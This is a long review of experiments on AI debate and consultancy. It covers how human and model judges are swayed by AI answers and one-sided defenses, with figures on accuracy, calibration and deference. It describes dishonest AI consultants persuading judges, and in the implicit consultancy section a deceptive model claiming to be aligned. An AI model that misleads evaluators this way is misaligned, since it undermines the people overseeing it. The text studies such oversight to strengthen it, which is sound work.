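Each format came in two versions. In the static version, the judge saw the whole three-round transcript at once. For static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant beforehand. In the interactive version, the judge read one round at a time and could type a comment or question before the next. Software randomly chose which side each consultant defended, without forcing an even split for each judge. With an even split, a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row could have guessed that the next ones were likely to be wrong.

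The judge entered a probability only after reading everything, so there is no record of the judge's prior credence. The form accepted steps of 5 points from 5% to 95%, excluding 50%. Khan and colleagues ran a separate test in which people saw the question and the two answers but no transcript. They chose correctly 60% of the time. The answers alone therefore contained some information about which was correct, although the judges in the 2023 experiment had mostly reported opening probabilities close to 50%.

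With a transcript, judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. Debate's advantage was clearly significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and barely significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, so being able to question the debaters didn't help them.

When half the claims are correct, the acceptance rate again equals 50% plus half the difference between judges' accuracy with correct consultants and their accuracy with incorrect ones. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse with incorrect consultants, so they must have accepted more than half of the claims. Because average accuracy was 78%, the rate can't have been above 72%. If judges did about as well with correct consultants as they did in debate, the rate was around 60%, close to the figure for human consultants in 2023.

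The 2024 experiment also used weaker consultants, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. With them, the gap in judge accuracy between correct and incorrect consultants shrank, so the acceptance rate must have moved closer to half. This fits the contrast between human and AI consultants in 2023. In both experiments, judges accepted more claims from more skilled consultants, even though the claim was equally visible. Skill could still work partly through the claim, since a skilled consultant might persuade mainly by telling the judge how to read ambiguous quotes.

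Language models were much worse than people at judging these consultancies. They were right only 54% of the time, compared with 76% when they judged debates. In a test that varied the number of rounds, correct and incorrect consultants both became less persuasive as the session went on, so the model judges were most inclined to accept the claim near the start. Khan and colleagues suspect that questioning made the judges less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with whatever the consultant told them. These judges were models from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

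### Errors from evidence the judge never saw

Both teams reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In consultancy, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the consultancy errors in the 2023 experiment and 74% in the 2024 one.

Michael and colleagues include a transcript that shows how this can happen, although the judge in it recovered. The story is about "changelings", people whose bodies doctors have altered to suit other planets. The question was about the main benefit of becoming one. The consultant argued for A, superhuman powers, but the correct answer was B, efficient labor and shorter prison sentences.

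The judge began by giving A a 45% probability, then raised it to 60% after the consultant quoted a fragment about the greater "advantages of changeling bodies". Over the next several rounds, the judge kept asking for the words on either side of that fragment, and the probability of A moved between 50% and 75%. The rest of the passage, revealed in pieces, explained that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling, that high pay attracted few people, and that a new law let convicts earn their freedom by becoming changelings. The judge lowered the probability of A to 40%, then 10%, and chose B.

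The fragment supported A when read alone, but in the story it introduced the reason for B. A judge who had read it before learning the claim would still have lacked the rest of the paragraph. Showing the evidence first can only correct how much weight a judge gives to the quotes shown, and most consultancy errors seem to have come from quotes that weren't shown. Michael and colleagues describe this judge's success as atypical.

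Khan and colleagues' label "too trusting" comes closer to describing a judge who overrates a claim. They applied it when a judge went along with an incorrect consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. This happened in 14% of the consultancy errors, or about 3% of all consultancies, since judges got 22% of consultancies wrong. The label leaves out cases where the judge mistook the consultant's weak evidence for strong evidence, which is the more likely effect of seeing the answer first.

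The labels also have a weakness, because the researchers assigned them knowing the right answer and with the story to hand. Once you know the answer, a line can seem obviously important, just as the half-hidden acquisition did to the business students who knew a company's earnings. Some of the judges the researchers labelled inattentive may have missed something that wasn't obvious at the time.

### Judges who decided too early

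Three of Michael and colleagues' error types are relevant to early commitment. The counts below assume that judges got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong, which is consistent with the percentages in the paper.

| Error | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ended the session after one round | 25% (6 sessions) | 8% (2 sessions) |
| Judge changed sides and ended the session at once | 8% (2 sessions) | 4% (1 session) |
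| Dishonest speaker played to the judge's false intuition | 29% (7 sessions) | 24% (6 sessions) |

In one of the debates that ended too soon, the judge started at 50%, read both opening statements, and found the honest debater's case weak. The judge said that switching after one round was unusual, but expected no useful follow-up and ended the debate at 70% for the wrong answer, before the honest debater could reply.

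This judge decided too early after comparing two claims, each shown with an argument, so the mistake did not come from seeing a single claimed answer. Stopping early caused more trouble in debate than in consultancy, and consultancies ran longer on average. We would expect the opposite if hearing just one claim made people settle on it quickly. Judges with only one source apparently felt the need to keep checking it. They told the researchers that consultancies were harder to judge because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

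The counts are small, and Michael and colleagues labelled only the sessions that judges got wrong. The table therefore omits how many judges stopped after one round and were right, so we can't tell from it how risky stopping early was. The false-intuition errors have more to do with what judges already found plausible than with the order in which they saw the information.

As a remedy, Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round after the first, and again after any change of sides. The later experiment in effect did this, because every session ran for three rounds. Of the 21 judges, 16 answered a survey partway through the project, and none said they usually decided after round one. This is only mildly reassuring, because a judge can lean toward an answer without noticing it. The mock jurors who distorted evidence had not reached a verdict either, but they were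 leaning toward one.

### Confidence in debate and consultancy

A judge who overrates the support for an answer should be too confident, so checking calibration is another way to look for the problem. If a judge is well calibrated, answers given 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. Michael and colleagues grouped final judgments into 10-point confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. Above 90% confidence, judges were overconfident in every setting. Below that level, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

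Overconfidence lowered the scores of judges in human consultancies. They averaged −1.24, of which the length penalty accounts for at most about 0.2. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% would have averaged −0.83 before that penalty. The consultancy judges picked the right answer about three times out of four, but they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and ending the session there.

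Khan and colleagues also found that judges were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, though debate judges were underconfident overall. In static debate, judges reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and they were 94% accurate on those. Judges could enter at most 95% confidence, whereas those in the 2023 experiment could enter 99%, which may explain part of the difference between the two results at the top of the scale.

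Overconfidence in consultancy is consistent with judges trusting selected quotes too much. But these measures pool confidence in the consultant with confidence that the consultant is lying. A judge who is 90% sure that a truthful consultant is lying adds to the same total as a judge who is 90% sure that a false claim is true. Splitting the results by whether the judge sided with the consultant would separate the two errors.

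### What the pilots and variants changed

Both teams tried other versions of their experiments, but none tested when the judge should learn the claim. In their pilots, Michael and colleagues varied the length limits and tried debates in which the judge could not speak. These debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. The researchers wondered whether the debaters, having read the story, suffered from the curse of knowledge. They also made the opening statements simultaneous so that neither debater could frame the question first, but the judge still saw both claims from those statements onward.

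Khan and colleagues report ten experiments with human judges, including the main test and the one without transcripts. Across the experiments, they varied the models, prompts, argument length and method for selecting persuasive arguments. Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in the experiments with GPT-4 models. In all of these sessions, the judge saw the claims along with the arguments.

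Khan and colleagues came closest to testing blinding when they had GPT-4-Turbo judge transcripts containing only quotes, only arguments, or both. The judge did much better with quotes alone than with both, in consultancy as well as debate. Any free text helped the side defending the wrong answer, which agrees with the laboratory finding that explanations raise confidence in whatever they explain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the claim, though, because a debate judge with only quotes still knew which debater was defending which answer. In consultancy, the judge's instructions did not name the defended answer, so removing the arguments may have hidden the claim as well as the explanation, and either or both could account for the improvement.

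Comparing debate with consultancy can't isolate the effect of showing claims at the start, because a debate adds both a second claim and an opponent who can expose lies and supply missing quotes. The error labels suggest that the opponent's contribution matters more. Neither experiment can show what happens when a claim matches something the judge already believes, because judges who can't see the passage start with almost no opinion.

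## Consultancy when the judge sees the AI's answer before checking it

In the hidden-passage experiments, the judge could not look anything up. People who consult an AI usually can look things up, but they read its answer first and check it afterwards, if at all. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested open consultancy with human judges under these conditions in *Confirmation bias* (AAAI 2026), which followed a longer 2025 preprint.

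### Forty-eight questions and three readings

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions were split equally among contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. The researchers altered the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the text into a search engine. One Lojban question asked for the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*.

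For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then clicked to reveal GPT-4's answer, with its step-by-step reasoning, and set the slider again. Finally, they searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI, and set it a third time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but the instructions said only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

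Everyone recorded a prediction before seeing the claim, so the experiment can't show whether predicting first helped. One of the two groups also saw six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check GPT-4's answer. For the funeral sentence, the first question was about the exact meanings of the two words.

### What the research did to judges' confidence

Participants reached the right answer 74% of the time without the suggested questions and 73% of the time with them, a difference that chance could explain. If they had accepted every answer from GPT-4, they would have been right 75% of the time and saved about 16 hours of searching. Someone who accepted 90% of GPT-4's right answers and finished at 74% would have caught only about a quarter of its wrong ones.

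In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose further after the research, even on the questions it had got wrong. But between the first slider and the last, the odds participants gave GPT-4's answer grew about twice as much when the answer was right as when it was wrong (odds ratio 2.06).

The paper plots these changes but doesn't give the numbers. The table's figures are estimates based on the odds ratio and the average gain on correct answers, assuming a participant who began at 50%.

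| Estimated final confidence in GPT-4's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggested questions | 88% | 78% |
| With suggested questions | 85% | 78% |

A judge who knew only that GPT-4 was right three times in four would be 75% confident in each of its answers. After 20 minutes of research, participants were about 75% confident in the wrong answers. The research did help them on the right answers, where their confidence ended well above 75%.

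The suggested questions made people more cautious only when GPT-4 was right. One reason may be that the suggestions weren't very good. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% would lead a layperson in a useful direction.

### Why confidence in the wrong answers rose

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Some participants' written explanations fit this. One participant researched each suggested question to see whether the results agreed with the AI, and found that they did. Another found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right.

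Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, so the second person's reasoning isn't foolish. Suppose research turns up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A judge who starts out 75% confident that the answer is right should rise to 82% after finding no contradiction and fall to 43% after finding one. If the answer is wrong, these judges will average 66%. Sound reasoning can make some judges more confident in a false answer, but over many false answers it should lower their average confidence.

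In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers went up. An unlucky set of 12 questions could explain this, especially if GPT-4 had learned its mistakes from the same misleading web pages that participants found. Otherwise, participants must not have been weighing their search results correctly.

Participants may have given GPT-4's track record its full weight only after their own research failed. Knowing they had 20 minutes of research ahead, they might have left the second slider near the middle. One participant described nearly the same reasoning. The research had not brought them close to an answer, so they went with the AI because it is right more often than not. This participant's confidence rose after the research because they deferred to the AI, not because they had misread anything.

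The searches may also have been one-sided. A wrong legal answer can state four rules correctly and misapply one of them. Someone who looks up each rule will find four confirmations, and may read every page fairly without searching for the exception that matters. The instructions encouraged this for the first 67 participants, who were told that if they finished early they should spend the remaining time checking specific claims in the AI's answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Recchia and colleagues report that confidence in wrong answers also rose among the other 39, who had no such instruction and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

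Searching mainly for support is a form of confirmation bias, so this explanation partly overlaps with theirs. Late deference is a different explanation. If judges search or read badly because they know the answer, showing it after the research should help, but if they are sensibly relying on a good source, hiding the answer altogether would deprive them of useful information. Testing which explanation is right would require another group that did the same research and saw GPT-4's answer only at the end.

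### Ten people who never saw the answer

The longer preprint describes a group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the other groups. But with so few people and such varied scores, their true average could plausibly be from about 64% to 82%. Recchia and colleagues did not plan this group in advance or assign people to it at random, and they left it out of the conference version.

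The ten people's scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of those 106. If the groups were otherwise alike and seeing the answer made no difference, the chance that the two best scores among all 116 people would both come from these ten would be less than 1%.

Perhaps the AI's answer helped poor researchers and held back good ones. That would fit the narrow spread in the main groups, since everyone who defers completely gets the same score. But the pattern became apparent only after the results were in, and the ten may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. Their accuracy on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would be a more direct test, but the preprint doesn't report it.

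### Reading an argument for each answer first

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested something closer to debate. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions on similar topics. Participants could chat freely with GPT-3.5 but could not search the web. GPT-3.5 had got one of the four questions wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

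| | Chat only | Both arguments, then chat |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (GPT-3.5 alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Average growth in the odds given to GPT-3.5's answer | about 5 times | about 3 times |

People who only chatted did significantly worse than GPT-3.5 alone. Those who had read both arguments did about as well as GPT-3.5, though their improvement over the first group was not statistically significant. They were more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

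These participants read a case for each answer before they could ask GPT-3.5 which one it preferred. The benefit could therefore come from hearing the other side, learning the AI's preference later, or both. However, their final probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, measured by the average squared distance from the truth. Judges who confidently defer to the AI score well on this measure when the AI is right three times in four.

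Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. That takes some skill, but it also depends on the AI being inconsistent. A newer model that told one coherent false story would be much harder to catch this way.

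### An earlier success that may have come from deference

These results were worse than an earlier experiment had suggested. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They thought careful questioning had helped, such as asking for specific facts or cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern. On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8.

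They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without the person evaluating any argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 70% of those and 70% of the rest. By answering what they know and copying the model otherwise, the person gets 82% right. The advantage over the model shrinks as the model correctly answers more of the questions the person knows, and disappears when it answers all of them correctly.

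The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this. People ask more about hard questions and get them wrong more often, so long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis weakens the case that cross-examination worked, but doesn't show that the questioning failed. The experiment also included reading questions from QuALITY, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. People had too little time to read the story, so they had few answers of their own to rely on.

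### Model judges with and without the AI's defense

Experiments with model judges can separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of its argument. Kenton and colleagues reported the first results on open consultancy in 2024. Their consultant chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges were about equally convinced by its right and wrong answers. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

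Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy by reusing the assigned sessions in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have picked, instead of running new ones. The judges' agreement therefore can't have come from knowing that the consultant had chosen its side.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from 2026, compares newer models in three formats. In answer-only judging, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer. In open consultancy, it also reads the proposer's defense of that answer. Debate adds a critic, who may agree or disagree. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

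In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of all questions on which the judge accepted a wrong answer, and the second is the percentage on which it rejected a right one.

| Proposer and judge | Answer only | With defense | With defense and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 16 / 21 | 28 / 3 | 19 / 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 13 / 11 | 18 / 1 | 8 / 0 |
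| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 17 / 5 | 16 / 4 | 9 / 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 13 / 4 | 14 / 5 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 11 / 14 | 13 / 10 | 15 / 8 |

On the puzzles, reading the defense made the judge more likely to accept the answer, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about 40% of the wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and about 70% after reading the defense. It still made fewer mistakes overall with the defense because it also rejected fewer right answers. On code, the defense had much less effect.

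One puzzle transcript in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how a judge can check an answer carefully and still miss the error. The proposer claimed that the correct grid was made of four copies of the original, some of them flipped. The judge compared each row with that description and accepted it. But the description was wrong, and the judge never tested it on a worked example that would have revealed the error. The freelancer who checked whether each research result agreed with GPT-4 made a similar mistake.

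*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, updated in June), a post by the same team, added mathematics problems. With all three pairs of models, the judge scored higher when it saw only the answer than when it also read the defense.

| Judge's score on mathematics | Answer only | With defense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
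| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. After reading transcripts, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the defense was producing false agreement. A commenter objected that macro-F1 favors judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, so it could make a judge who often agrees look worse than it is. Elasky and colleagues replied by showing that debate still beat consultancy on accuracy and on a measure that scores random guessing as zero. Their reply did not cover answer-only judging, so the objection still applies to the mathematics results above.

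The critic may not have made judges more discerning either. In debates between the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap is due to the critic failing on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues think their judges often agreed with the critic without scrutiny, which would mean debate mostly gave them a better source to defer to.

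Telling the judge to be suspicious did not reliably help. The original prompt for code included a warning that the proposer's defense was biased and an instruction to make independent checks. When the researchers removed these and related instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by about 8 points of macro-F1, both when it saw the answer alone and when it saw the defense. The gpt-oss judge got worse, partly because it began returning badly formatted verdicts.

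All of these judges saw the proposed answer at the start, including those who saw nothing else. The results show how a one-sided defense can add to the answer's influence, but not what effect showing the answer later would have.

### When the judge only expects the answer

A judge who knows, or thinks they know, what the AI would say may lean toward that answer before any debate begins, even if they haven't been shown it. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy. In their example, an evaluator must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. The evaluator can guess the claim in advance. The model's accuracy on other subjects may make the claim seem credible, and the evaluator's employer may hope it is true.

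In this example, the expected claim should carry almost no weight, because an aligned model and a deceptive one would both say they were aligned. By contrast, a lawyer who correctly guesses what a reliable model would say about a contract has some evidence about the contract. The problem hardly arises in assigned consultancy, because a coin flip decides which side the consultant argues and nobody can predict the result. Experiments of that kind may therefore miss a bias that matters in real evaluations.

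Nobody has yet measured how strong this effect is. Recchia and colleagues propose that other researchers deliberately create the bias by showing judges the model's ordinary answer before a debate or other protocol begins. This would test whether the protocol still works when judges start out inclined to trust the model.

Such a test would need a second group that doesn't see the answer first, to measure how much bias the preview causes. It should also report results for right and wrong answers separately, because a protocol that makes judges suspicious of everything will help them catch more wrong answers but also lead them to reject right ones. Recchia and colleagues would also like to know whether extra time helps or harms judges who start out believing the wrong answer. In their experiment, another 20 minutes made those judges more confident.

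## Having judges record their own answer first

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers each recorded a prediction before seeing what GPT-4 said. The judges in the 2023 debates also recorded their own answers first. Recording a first answer lets researchers measure how far a session moved each judge. It might also make judges harder to mislead, because they have already worked out an answer themselves. A study can measure how far judges moved without establishing whether recording a first answer protected them.

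### What a first answer lets researchers calculate

If judges don't record a first answer, researchers can only count how often the final verdict agrees with the AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs, used two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which a person changed their first answer to match the AI's. A judge who believed A both before and after a consultant argued for it adds to the agreement fraction but not to the switch fraction.

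When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. According to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move only about 30% of the way towards advice on average.

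Suppose a judge gives A a 40% chance, hears a consultant argue for A, and finishes at 70%. If we treat the claim as advice to answer 100%, the judge moved 30 of a possible 60 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. But consultants don't usually state a probability, so the 100% is arbitrary. We can avoid this problem by measuring the change in odds instead. Going from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds on A by 3.5, and a judge who began at 80% would have to reach 93% for the same change. If the claim and the quotes arrived together, though, we can't tell from either calculation which of them moved the judge.

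Researchers can also measure prior opinion without asking the judges. Khan and colleagues did this by testing other people who saw no arguments. This avoids influencing the judges, but researchers can't tell which judges changed sides.

### Forecasts with a risk score

The theoretical case for answering first is that two sources are more useful together when they make different mistakes. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, modeled an algorithm that gives a person a shortlist to choose from. If the person ranks the options independently, the pair can find the best option more often than either would alone, even when both are equally accurate. If the algorithm's ranking pulls the person's ranking towards it, the pair does worse. Answering first keeps a judge's first answer independent, but the proposed answer can still influence their final one.

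Three teams compared people who answered before seeing an AI's advice with people who saw the advice from the start. In all three experiments, the people who answered first had already looked at the evidence, such as an X-ray, so they were like a debate judge who records an opinion after reading the quotes. The results apply less directly to the 2023 judges, who gave their prior credence knowing only the question and the two answers.

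Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people online to make forecasts. One group of 1,156 read profiles of criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Another 732 estimated whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person made 40 forecasts, in steps of 10 percentage points, and earned a bonus based on this score:

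score = 1 − (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.75.

Green and Chen randomly assigned people to six versions of the task. Some never saw the algorithm's risk score, some saw it alongside the profile, and some made a forecast, saw the score and then forecast again.

| Average forecasting score | Defendants | Loans |
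|---|---|---|
| Never saw the risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Saw it at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Answered first: first forecast | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answered first: final forecast | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Answering first produced the best human forecasts in both settings. The advantage over seeing the risk score from the start was statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.02) but tiny, with effect sizes of d = 0.03 and 0.05.

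The third row suggests that much of the advantage came from earlier cases. These people had not yet seen the risk score for the case in front of them, but they did almost as well as people who had. Green and Chen think that seeing the risk score after each forecast taught them to forecast better. They may only have needed to learn that bad outcomes were fairly uncommon. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of release and 26% of the borrowers defaulted, so a person who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.781 on defendants and 0.806 on borrowers. A debate judge can't learn this kind of lesson, because each story is new and experimenters usually make both answers equally likely to be correct.

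Answering first did not make people better at recognizing bad advice. Green and Chen found no relationship between how accurate a risk score was and how much people who had answered first relied on it.

Answering first did seem to reduce racial bias. When the risk score was higher than people's own estimates, those who saw it at once gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. Among people who answered first, the gap was 0.07. But Green and Chen measured the score's influence from different starting points in the two groups. For people who answered first, they used each person's own first forecast, which may already have contained some of the bias. For the others, they used the average forecast of people who never saw the score. A simpler measure that avoids this problem is how far final forecasts departed from the risk score for each race. The racial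 gap on that measure was also smaller among people who answered first, at 0.6 percentage points compared with 2.3.

### Wrong advice about meals and X-rays

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested how people respond to wrong advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some designs showed the suggestion at once. In others, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. Each person used two randomly chosen designs.

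| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 72% | 67% | 40% |

The last row is estimated from the others, assuming the AI was wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions. Holding the suggestion back made people follow wrong advice less often, but they also seem to have rejected more good advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot. People without AI were right on 49% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27% for people who saw its suggestion late.

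Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs for the main comparison and found no significant differences among them. The 16-point drop in following wrong advice therefore can't be attributed to choosing first. If waiting 30 seconds works equally well, people may only need time alone with the question, without recording an answer. People rated the designs that held the suggestion back as more complex.

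In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the image. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis, clicked to reveal the AI's assessment, and could then revise. The researchers balanced the groups for experience but don't describe the assignment as random.

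| | AI shown with the image | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The clearer findings are the ones the researchers expected radiologists to disagree about least. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing would have been right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the AI alone.

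The radiologists who diagnosed first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments. Even when they had disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5% of cases. Their final diagnoses were therefore close to what they would have been without the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes extra effort, and they cite research in which people regretted reversing a decision even when the reversal improved the result.

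Diagnosing first did not take longer. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, although individual speeds varied so much that a small difference could have gone unnoticed. But the radiologists who diagnosed first thought less of the AI. They found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work. They also seemed less troubled by disagreeing with it. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11%. With so few radiologists, both comparisons are tentative.

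Seeing the AI's output early made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the radiologists who saw its output immediately reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who diagnosed first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the urgent findings more carefully regardless of what the AI indicated.

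Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Fogliato and others that used a setup similar to Green and Chen's and detected no effect of timing on anchoring or accuracy.

### How often the advice must be wrong

Answering first seems to make people less willing to take advice in general. Whether this helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. If answering first adds g points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and costs c points when it is right, it pays off when

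share of advice that is wrong > c / (g + c)

In the meal experiment, the gain from holding the suggestion back was about 19 points and the loss was about 5, so the threshold is 21%. For the clearer X-ray findings, diagnosing first gained 4 points and lost 2, so the threshold is 33%. Both thresholds are rough, because the X-ray differences are about as large as their margins of error and the meal figures combine three designs.

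In assigned consultancy, half of the claims are wrong, well above both thresholds. Open consultancy is a less clear case. Kenton and colleagues' consultants were wrong on 12% to 29% of questions, and newer models would presumably be wrong less often on the same questions. As the AI becomes more accurate, a general reluctance to accept its answers causes more errors than it prevents. Judges would then need to get better at telling good claims from bad ones, and none of these experiments shows that answering first helps them do this.

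The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues can't show whether answering first helps, because every participant did so. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing inaccurate advice. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, because people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart. Time pressure, which was applied to half of the images, did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

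In their final estimates, the pathologists gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimates, while the radiologists barely responded to it. The two-week delay before the pathologists' final estimates may explain some of this. A radiologist had to overrule a diagnosis entered moments earlier, whereas a pathologist looked at the image afresh. It is also easier to shift an estimate by a few points than to reverse a yes-or-no answer. If the delay does matter, researchers could measure judges' first answers and then wait before continuing, so that the judges feel little commitment to those answers.

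### Debate judges who began with an opinion

Two recent experiments recorded what human judges believed before and after debate or consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical masks. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held skeptical ones. They recorded an answer and their confidence, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers also used climate claims, but only with model judges.

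| Judge accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, skeptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a gap that Rahman and colleagues highlight as an improvement. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, and most of the remaining gap arose because consultancy lowered it. Skeptical judges ended 4.7 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

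The recorded first answers also show how often judges switched to the consultant's answer after recording the opposite one. The consultant's side was chosen at random, as in other assigned consultancies.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's claim | Sessions | Judge finished on the consultant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 81% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
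| Right | Wrong | 140 | 51% |

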